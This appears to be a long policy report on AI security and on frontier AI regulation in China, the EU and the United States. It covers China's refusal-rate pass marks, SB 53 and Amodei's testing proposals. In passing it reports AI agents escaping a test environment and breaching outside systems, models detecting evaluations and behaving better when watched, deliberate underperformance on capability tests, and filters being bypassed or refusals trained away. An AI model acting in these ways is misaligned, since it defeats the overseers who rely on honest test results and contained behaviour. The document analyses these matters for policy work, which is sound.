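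For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible projects. The ten most important included confidential computing, a tamper-proof module for weights, and mathematical proofs of a system's security. The six most cost-effective were a library of resources, specifications for red-teaming, plans for responding to incidents, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, studies of how AI systems might attack their own hosts, and better information-sharing. A developer seeking the most security for its money would therefore start with documents and coordination before new hardware. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell red-teaming and monitoring.

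### What developers report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced stricter security for the company's Claude Opus 4 model. This level 3 comes from Anthropic's own safety policy and differs from RAND's level 3. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by 2026 the policy required protection against insiders and recommended RAND's level 4 for the industry.

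Other companies disclose less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, could only estimate the companies' level of security, because none had stated it publicly. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of the defences would help attackers, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a developer is secure or has only written a good policy.

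A developer can miss a breach of its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used a flaw to get unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights, but the contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. RAND's levels concern theft of the weights, so a duty based on those levels would not necessarily prevent this kind of misuse.

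### Which duties would demand invention

A duty to report breaches would probably lead to little invention by AI developers. It could still help other developers and regulators learn about attacks they might otherwise miss. A duty to keep a written security plan would mostly lead to compliance spending. Some AI laws and company policies already contain security requirements, and their effect on invention depends on whether they require more than breach reports and written plans.

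Requiring RAND's security level 3 would mainly force developers to adopt existing security measures. If a developer has weak security, adopting these measures might protect the public more than any invention in the next few years.

A duty would demand invention if it set a standard that current technology can't meet. For example, it could require that the weights remain unreadable even to someone who controls the computer and has physical access to the chip. Chipmakers could choose how to meet the requirement, and hired attackers could test the result on sample machines. The deadline would have to be several years away, since Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to build into chips. *CloakLM* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at about 92 percent, so Nvidia would have to do much of the inventing, though the duty might not apply to the company. A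 rule for all frontier developers would at least guarantee Nvidia and its rivals a market for more secure chips, as the exhaust limits did for catalyst makers.

A regulator could also limit how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, stealing them through that connection would take more than seven months. An inspector could check the limit without judging the rest of the company's security. But 100 kilobytes is about 17,000 words, and a popular chatbot may need to send out far more than that each second. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without harming legitimate use. The risk to legitimate use would give developers a reason to look for better ways to tell ordinary answers from stolen weights.

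Developers might meet even a very strict duty without inventing much. Thiergart and colleagues' design for level 5 has no connection to outside networks, so it suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research. That developer could meet much of the standard with guards, shielded buildings and encrypted drives carried between sites. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can't disconnect it from outside networks, and has much more reason to pay for new hardware.

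A duty to protect research ideas would also lead mostly to spending. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some of these ideas in a brief conversation. No chip can prevent that, so developers would have to rely on vetting staff and limiting what each person knows.

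## China's mandatory tests for generative AI

China has set several numerical pass marks for what chatbots write, although no single number can show a regulator whether a developer's systems are secure. Since 2023, companies have had to satisfy the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Since 2024, a government committee has published the scores they should reach. The tests mostly concern political and social content.

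### The 2023 rules and the filing process

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under the measures, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that could harm national security. Article 17 also requires any service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. This covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators.

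Scholars disagreed about whether filing was a formality or a licence. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. Their accounts suggest it works like a licence. A company submits its own test results, along with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. It also gives officials accounts so that they can question the model before its release. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and tries again.

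Officials do not publish the questions they ask. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that one company failed the first round for reasons it did not understand and passed after some guesswork. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* quotes an employee as saying the whole process took the company several months.

Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, gives official totals of 64 approved services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration because they run on a model that has already been filed.

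These totals can't show how hard the test is because they leave out companies that gave up or are still trying. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may avoid the test by selling only to businesses or by launching abroad first.

### From technical document to national standard

The detailed scores first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that helped draft the document. Companies that file must assess themselves against it and submit a report.

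A national standard with nearly the same title as TC260-003, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on TC260-003 and keeps the same list of risks and pass marks. The main pass mark is still among the requirements, but the limits on refusals are now in an appendix of reference methods. The new standard serves the same filing process, so it has in effect replaced TC260-003, although it does not explicitly repeal it.

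The national standard is officially "recommended", but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, predicted that it would become binding in practice because companies use it to show regulators that they comply with the Interim Measures. The standard is partly a performance standard, because it sets scores for the model's answers, and partly a design standard, because it covers how companies train their data labellers and monitor their users. TC260-003 let a company use a different safeguard if it could prove that the safeguard worked equally well.

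### The test, step by step

The developer first checks its training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, it checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection. People then read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the full training set, and at least 96 percent of them must be free of all the listed risks. Software also checks at least 10 percent of the full set, and 98 percent of that sample must meet the same standard.

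There are 31 listed risks in five groups. The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all of them and updates it at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
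| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about the first two groups. The developer can divide the other 870 as it likes.

It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Under TC260-003 the model must meet this threshold three times, once with people judging the answers, once with a keyword search and once with a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden content).

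The last step tests refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the first two groups of risks, and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. The developer then tests the model on at least 300 questions drawn from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

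Suppose a developer uses a filter that gives each question a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. The figures below are invented.

| Filter | Forbidden questions refused, out of 300 | Permitted questions refused, out of 300 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, low threshold | 297 (99%) | 45 (15%) | Refuses too many permitted questions |
| Original, high threshold | 270 (90%) | 6 (2%) | Refuses too few forbidden questions |
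| Improved | 291 (97%) | 9 (3%) | Passes |

A low threshold makes the filter block a question about the geography of Tibet along with one about Tibetan independence, while a high threshold lets through too many forbidden questions. If no threshold in between meets both limits, the developer has to find a filter that is better at distinguishing forbidden questions from acceptable ones. If the only limit were on forbidden questions let through, the developer could meet it by blocking more questions, so adding the second limit creates an incentive to improve the technology.

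### How hard is it to pass?

The self-assessment is easy to game. The developer writes the questions, runs the test and usually judges the answers, so it has even more control than European carmakers had over their emissions tests. The sample is also small, so a model with a true refusal rate of 94 percent on forbidden questions would have roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching 95 percent on 300 questions, and its developer could try again with a new sample.

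Bit Wise also points out that the draft required no red-teaming. A model that refused a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests could pass even if it answered when a user claimed to be researching foreign misinformation. The final standard goes slightly further, suggesting that developers collect questions that could make their own model produce risky answers and retest the model after each update.

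The officials' own tests are harder to game because developers don't see the questions in advance. They also appear stricter. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial regulators often want higher scores than the written rules require. According to Bit Wise, NetEase advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to make sure their models refuse at least 97 percent of the forbidden ones. NetEase has a commercial reason to make the test sound difficult, but the reports of repeated attempts support its claim.

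The written pass marks did not rise between 2024 and 2025, although the models improved. A fixed standard becomes easier to meet as technology advances, as the American fuel-economy standard did. The Chinese regulator can offset this by asking harder questions, but a secret standard leaves developers unsure where the limit is, which gives them a reason to block too much.

The penalty for skipping the process is losing the right to operate, and the CAC enforces its rules. By July 2026, a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

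### What developers did to pass

Developers mostly combined two methods described in ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, training the model towards approved values and filtering by keyword. TC260-003 specifies a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Chinese internet companies had been filtering messages and search results by keyword for years. Classifiers and refusal training were also familiar, since Western developers use both to stop models from giving dangerous instructions.

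The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that some companies took these methods further by building systems that replace a problematic answer in real time, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is considered a leader in this. In a test by a Fudan University laboratory, ByteDance's chatbot had a safety compliance rate of 66.4 percent, against 7.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test is not the official one, but the gap suggests that the rules require something that an ordinary chatbot doesn't already do.

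Other companies hired agencies to train their chatbots to pass the 2,000-question test. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a "cottage industry" of these agencies, which work like exam tutors. They sell compliance by teaching chatbots to give acceptable answers, though they may improve their methods as they do so.

In April 2024 Alibaba argued that regulators should be less strict about training data, because good data is scarce, and rely more on controlling what the model produces. The cheapest way to control output is often to add a filter to a finished model, which leaves the model unchanged.

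### What five chatbots block

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied these filters in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions and put each to five chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times per version. They also recorded the data each service sent to their browser, which let them see answers that the service had begun to send and then hidden from the user.

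| Service (company) | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where most blocking happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 (78%) | The answer |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 (49%) | The answer |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 (37%) | The answer |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 (26%) | The question |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 (6%) | The question |

Filters on questions were very consistent. Four of the services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both forms of Chinese. Blocking was erratic when services filtered answers, because a model words its reply differently each time. Services blocked their answer to a question at least once in 349 cases, but blocked it in all five attempts in only 29 of those cases.

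DeepSeek and Qwen had often sent nearly all of an answer to the browser before they blocked it. In one test, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping when asked who leads China, and then a filter replaced the reply with a content warning. The filter was compensating for a model that had not learned what to avoid, but it also blocked the answer to what is arguably a question about China's political system. Under the standard, models should answer such questions.

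Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services still rely on "traditional, dated blocking strategies", which is evidence that the firms adopted existing technology rather than inventing something new. But they counted only blocking by outside filters, not refusals the model had learned. ByteDance's low figure may mean that it trained Doubao to avoid sensitive subjects, which is harder to detect and could involve newer methods. Ito and Takaguchi observe in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (2025) that Chinese models give "politically correct" answers as well as refusing sensitive questions, so a count of refusals also understates the effect of the rules.

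DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. A person who downloads them gets what the model learned in training but not the filters on the company's website. Some of the censorship remains in the weights, so in February 2025 the American company Perplexity had to retrain DeepSeek's R1 model to make it answer questions it avoided. Perplexity's retraining also shows how easily a user can undo learned refusals.

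The 2025 standard partly addresses this for models that run on phones by requiring a filter that updates whenever the phone is online. It can't do the same for weights that someone downloads and runs on a private computer.

### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

TC260-003 included one sentence on more extreme risks, an instruction for companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 set no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the sentence. Instructions for a weapon might count as content that endangers national security, but a developer can meet every minimum for the question bank without including any questions about weapons.

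Chinese research on these risks has nevertheless grown, according to surveys by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models. The laboratory also tested models for abilities such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. In September TC260 issued a new version of its general AI safety framework, which discusses loss of control but sets no pass marks.

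The mandatory test is unlikely to have caused much of this work, because such research doesn't help a company pass. State support is a more plausible cause. The Shanghai laboratory is government-backed, and besides working on extreme risks, it helped draft TC260-003, which sets out the content test. Researchers in China were also responding to the same advances in AI as researchers elsewhere.

Comparing who does the research, and on which risks, could help separate the effect of the mandate from that of state funding. The mandate would have increased research most at companies that have to file, and on the 31 listed risks, while state funding would have increased it most at universities and public laboratories, including on risks that the test omits. The known examples fit the pattern expected from state funding, but they are too few to measure either effect. Even a full count would have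 to be compared with counts from countries that had no such mandate, because interest in AI safety rose worldwide after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Where the pass marks direct effort

China's experience suggests that a numerical test directs developers' effort to what it measures. Companies built keyword lists, classifiers and question banks for political and social content, and the rule gave them no similar reason to study whether a model could escape human control. But Chinese internet companies would probably have censored their chatbots even without a 90 percent pass mark, because the government had long held them responsible for political content on their other services. The evidence also doesn't show that the test drew researchers away from more serious risks.

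Another government could use the paired limits to require, for example, that a model refuse requests for help with biological weapons while still answering ordinary biology questions. Developers would then have a reason to invent more precise safeguards. A 95 percent refusal rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but the pass mark would have to be much higher for instructions that could kill thousands of people. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 versions of a request has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

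Testing for loss of control would require a different method. An examiner can judge a political answer by reading it, but a model's statement that it would never copy itself is poor evidence of what it would do with access to a computer. The examiner would have to give the model that access in a secure setting and watch what it did.

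## Testing and disclosure laws for frontier AI in Europe and the United States

European and American laws for frontier developers cover the severe risks that China's test leaves out, such as biological weapons and models that escape human control. But none sets a numerical pass mark. A developer mostly has to write a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the government.

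Two of the four main laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, are in force as of December 2026. The other two, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most developers that offer such a model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

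The Act gives few details, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company first writes a framework that divides each risk into levels and states which levels it would consider unacceptable. The framework must cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the company tests for these risks, normally with outside evaluators. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. After a serious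 incident, it must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can test a model itself, order changes, withdraw the model from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

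### California, New York and Illinois

California first tried to enact a stricter law, SB 1047, which the legislature approved in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, include a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster.

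Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate over the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics feared that the fixed threshold would become obsolete, covering routine development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest an alternative.

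The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the new bill left out the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying also weakened SB 53.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights and govern their own use of new models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state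 a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) notes that the version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53.

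Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the audits and the frameworks they check will not be compulsory until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
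|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Similar to California |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Required |
| Outside check | Evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | None | None | Yearly audit |
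| Maximum penalty | 3% of revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to the other states |
| Required level of safety | "Acceptable" risk, which the company defines first | None | None | None |

A developer with revenue of $50 billion could pay up to $1.5 billion in penalties in Europe, but California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to collect as much.

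### Who decides what is safe enough?

Strictly speaking, a duty to publish a document is a design standard, but disclosure is worth counting separately because it works partly through how customers, journalists and lawmakers react.

| Duty | Kind of rule | Who judges whether the result is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write a risk framework | Design standard | The developer, with review by the AI Office in the EU |
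| Follow the framework | Performance standard, if the framework contains a measurable limit | The developer sets the limit |
| Test models for severe risks (EU) | Design standard | The developer, within methods described in the code |
| Keep risks acceptable (EU) | Performance standard | The developer, then the AI Office |
| Publish model reports | Disclosure | The public |
| Report serious incidents | Disclosure | The government |
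| Hire an auditor (Illinois) | Design standard | The auditor, using the developer's framework |

The American laws mostly require companies to write and follow their own plans. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as choosing transparency over control or limits on what models can do. Even in the Illinois audits, auditors will check whether companies comply "with their own standards", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

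Suppose two developers have filters that miss 3 percent of dangerous requests. One promised in its framework to miss no more than 5 percent, and the other promised no more than 1 percent. Their products are equally safe, but only the second developer has broken the law. It could look for a better filter or raise the promised limit to 3 percent. California lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The second developer would probably face some embarrassment, but it could have avoided the problem by leaving the number out of its framework.

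In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company that can settle such a dispute by clarifying its own framework does not have to invent safer technology.

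The EU's rules can be stricter because the AI Office may reject a company's view of what risk is acceptable. But to do that, the office would need its own standard of acceptable risk, and neither the AI Act nor the code of practice gives it a numerical threshold. The code's requirement that companies protect their model weights against outside criminals and insiders comes closer to setting a minimum result.

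The case for letting companies write the plan is that regulators don't yet know what to demand. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the choice between acting early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting until people get hurt. On this view, SB 53 gathers evidence for better laws, because companies must disclose the basis for their practices and the government can check it. Of the report's 13 writers, one has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California agency that receives incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, also argues that disclosure is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

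Both arguments are good reasons not to write a detailed design standard into law. They are weaker reasons not to require a minimum result, because a limit on outcomes doesn't tell engineers which method to use. The companies' reports will provide useful evidence only if the government can compare them, and officials may not be able to tell which company is safest if every developer picks its own tests and thresholds.

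### What compliance costs

The best-known European estimates of compliance costs are of little use for frontier models, because they concern the part of the AI Act that covers high-risk uses such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required one, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

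Invented figures can give a rough idea of the cost to a frontier developer. Suppose it employs 30 people on compliance at $400,000 each and pays $8 million a year to outside evaluators and auditors. The total of $20 million is 4 percent of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, but 0.04 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. If the developer would have employed 25 of those people anyway, the laws add only $10 million.

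The estimate leaves out the biggest possible cost, which is delay. If a new model brings in an extra $10 million a day, holding it back for two weeks costs $140 million. SB 53 should rarely cause such a delay, because it requires a report when a company releases a model but does not require approval. The EU's power to order changes could cause one.

Most of the $20 million would be compliance spending. The outside evaluators might develop better tests, but only if their clients had a reason to want them.

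### What has changed so far

Leading developers had published safety frameworks well before these laws applied, and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write them. The laws therefore made an existing practice mandatory. California's law clearly led Anthropic to publish a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, but publishing a framework is not the same as adding a new safeguard.

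The EU's code requires companies to consider the risk of harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. The code may have contributed, but DeepMind had studied manipulation for some time and might have made the change anyway.

This difference between the laws could help researchers measure their effect. If the code encourages invention, companies should develop more new tests for manipulation than they did before 2025, and the increase should be larger than for risks they already studied. A decline in interest in studying manipulation among developers that don't sell in Europe would be further evidence of this effect. Other explanations would still be possible, such as models becoming more persuasive.

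No published study appears to have isolated the effect of any of these laws on safety methods. The comparison that worked for Europe's carbon market, between thousands of firms on either side of a threshold, would be hard to repeat. The AI laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, and a developer just below the threshold differs from OpenAI in almost every respect. The same companies have also faced lawsuits, alarming incidents and pressure from employees, which could also have led them to develop new safety methods. The laws are so new that any method they prompted might still be unfinished or secret.

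The reporting rules had a disappointing early test. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer can count in some cases. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without a user's request if that raised the risk of a disaster, even if nobody was hurt.

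Europe's rule has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the reporting duty depends on how one definition is read. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. Near misses of this kind are the most useful incidents for improving safeguards, because they show how a control failed before anyone died, but a law that requires reports only of disasters will collect very few of them.

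California officials responded in November 2026 by recommending that the reporting duty be expanded (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has also passed laws to set up organisations that verify AI systems and a register of AI auditors. These could create customers for people who invent better tests.

### Models that recognise a test

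Evaluators increasingly encounter models that show signs of detecting tests. A model may detect a test because the scenario looks artificial, contains too obvious a temptation or resembles published examples. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the result is too optimistic, as it was for Volkswagen's diesel cars. Unlike those cars, which engineers programmed to detect tests, a model may learn to do so during ordinary training.

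For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80 percent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 2 percent of all tests. If a later version detects 95 percent but misbehaves just as often in real use, the observed rate will fall to 0.5 percent and the model will appear four times safer.

The opposite problem can occur in tests for dangerous abilities. A model that deliberately does badly in a test of its biological knowledge may seem to need fewer safeguards than it does.

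A legal pass mark would worsen the problem of models recognising tests if developers kept adjusting a model until it passed. Some adjustments would make the model safer and others would only make it better at recognising the test, and the score would not distinguish them. Disclosure is also risky because models learn from text on the internet, so a detailed public description of a test may help the next model recognise it.

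The EU's code asks developers to guard against models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities. Nobody has a reliable way to do this, so the requirement could encourage safety innovation. Evaluators can build tests from records of real work, keep some tests secret, compare test results with behaviour after release, or look inside the model for signs that it detects a test. But the code will lead developers to improve these methods only if the AI Office refuses evidence from tests that a model can easily detect. The state laws let developers decide how to handle such questions in their own frameworks.

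### Proposals that would bind harder

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing by the federal government. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) expanded the proposal into five principles for legislation.

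*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes what the five principles would require. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just when they sell it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model, and the government could block its release or even its training. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A waiting period would stop companies from immediately using a much stronger model to build the next one. The government would also moderate how fast the industry's models improve.

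The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period. For the last principle, Amodei would block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities, rather than cap the computing power used for research. He prefers this method because it rewards companies for making models safer, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Parekh also observes that the combined powers would amount to something like a licence to train.

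| Law or proposal | Outside testing or audit | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluators, and the AI Office if it chooses | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing it |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | A federal evaluator | No |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | Independent testing at every stage | Yes, by ordering a shutdown in an emergency |
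| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Government or licensed testers | Yes, including during training |

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release. A company could therefore launch a model even after a worrying result.

A regulator's power to block a model would give developers a much stronger reason to invent than any existing American law does. Suppose a regulator will not approve a model until it sees convincing evidence of safety, and each day of waiting costs the developer $10 million. A new test or safeguard that convinced the regulator 30 days sooner would be worth $300 million to the developer. A misleading test that did the same would be worth just as much, so the testers would need their own experts and independence from the company.

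A fixed 60-day waiting period lasts just as long whether or not the developer finds a better safeguard, so it gives researchers more time without rewarding them for what they discover. A government could add an incentive by ending the wait early for a model that passed demanding tests, or extending it for one that failed. But ending it early would defeat the purpose if the wait is mainly meant to give society time to adapt.

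The effect of these rules would depend on what the regulator accepted as evidence. A power to block "unacceptable" risks could be the strictest rule in the industry or not strict at all, depending on how officials used it. A licensed tester that recognised only today's methods would discourage safer but unfamiliar ones, much as American nuclear regulators discouraged new reactor designs.

A more basic difficulty is that the waiting period and California's proposed limits both require a definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new regulation, asks whether the term would cover an engineer using a coding agent to improve a training program, or the agent running the experiments and choosing the best results. Developers already do much of this. Without a clear definition, they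 might find legal ways around the rules faster than they find ways to make self-improvement safe.

### Capture, small firms and foreign rivals

Some critics doubt that an industry leader should design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A slowdown would benefit the leading company. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit. Testing requirements are prone to this because an established company can afford them more easily than a new rival.

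Amodei's plan gives the decisions to government agencies and licensed testers, and he argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic would also have to submit its own models. These provisions address the concern about self-regulation better than the concern about competition, because Anthropic could lose some sales and still gain if its rivals lost more. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by letting developers use any qualified method to meet the rule and by preventing them from choosing or paying their own testers.

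Support from a regulated company can also be a sign that a law requires little of it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. The endorsement may show that the laws are sensible, but OpenAI already did much of what they require. That explanation is less plausible when a frontier developer supports a power to stop its own training.

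Small companies are mostly exempt from these laws. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and few organisations can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The burden would be heaviest on a company that had just crossed the thresholds. Phasing in the duties would help, as would publicly funded tests that several companies could share. Secret rules may hurt small firms more than strict rules do, because a company can't design a product to meet a standard it isn't allowed to see. Small firms have complained that Washington is keeping private a federal framework that large developers discussed with the White House in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

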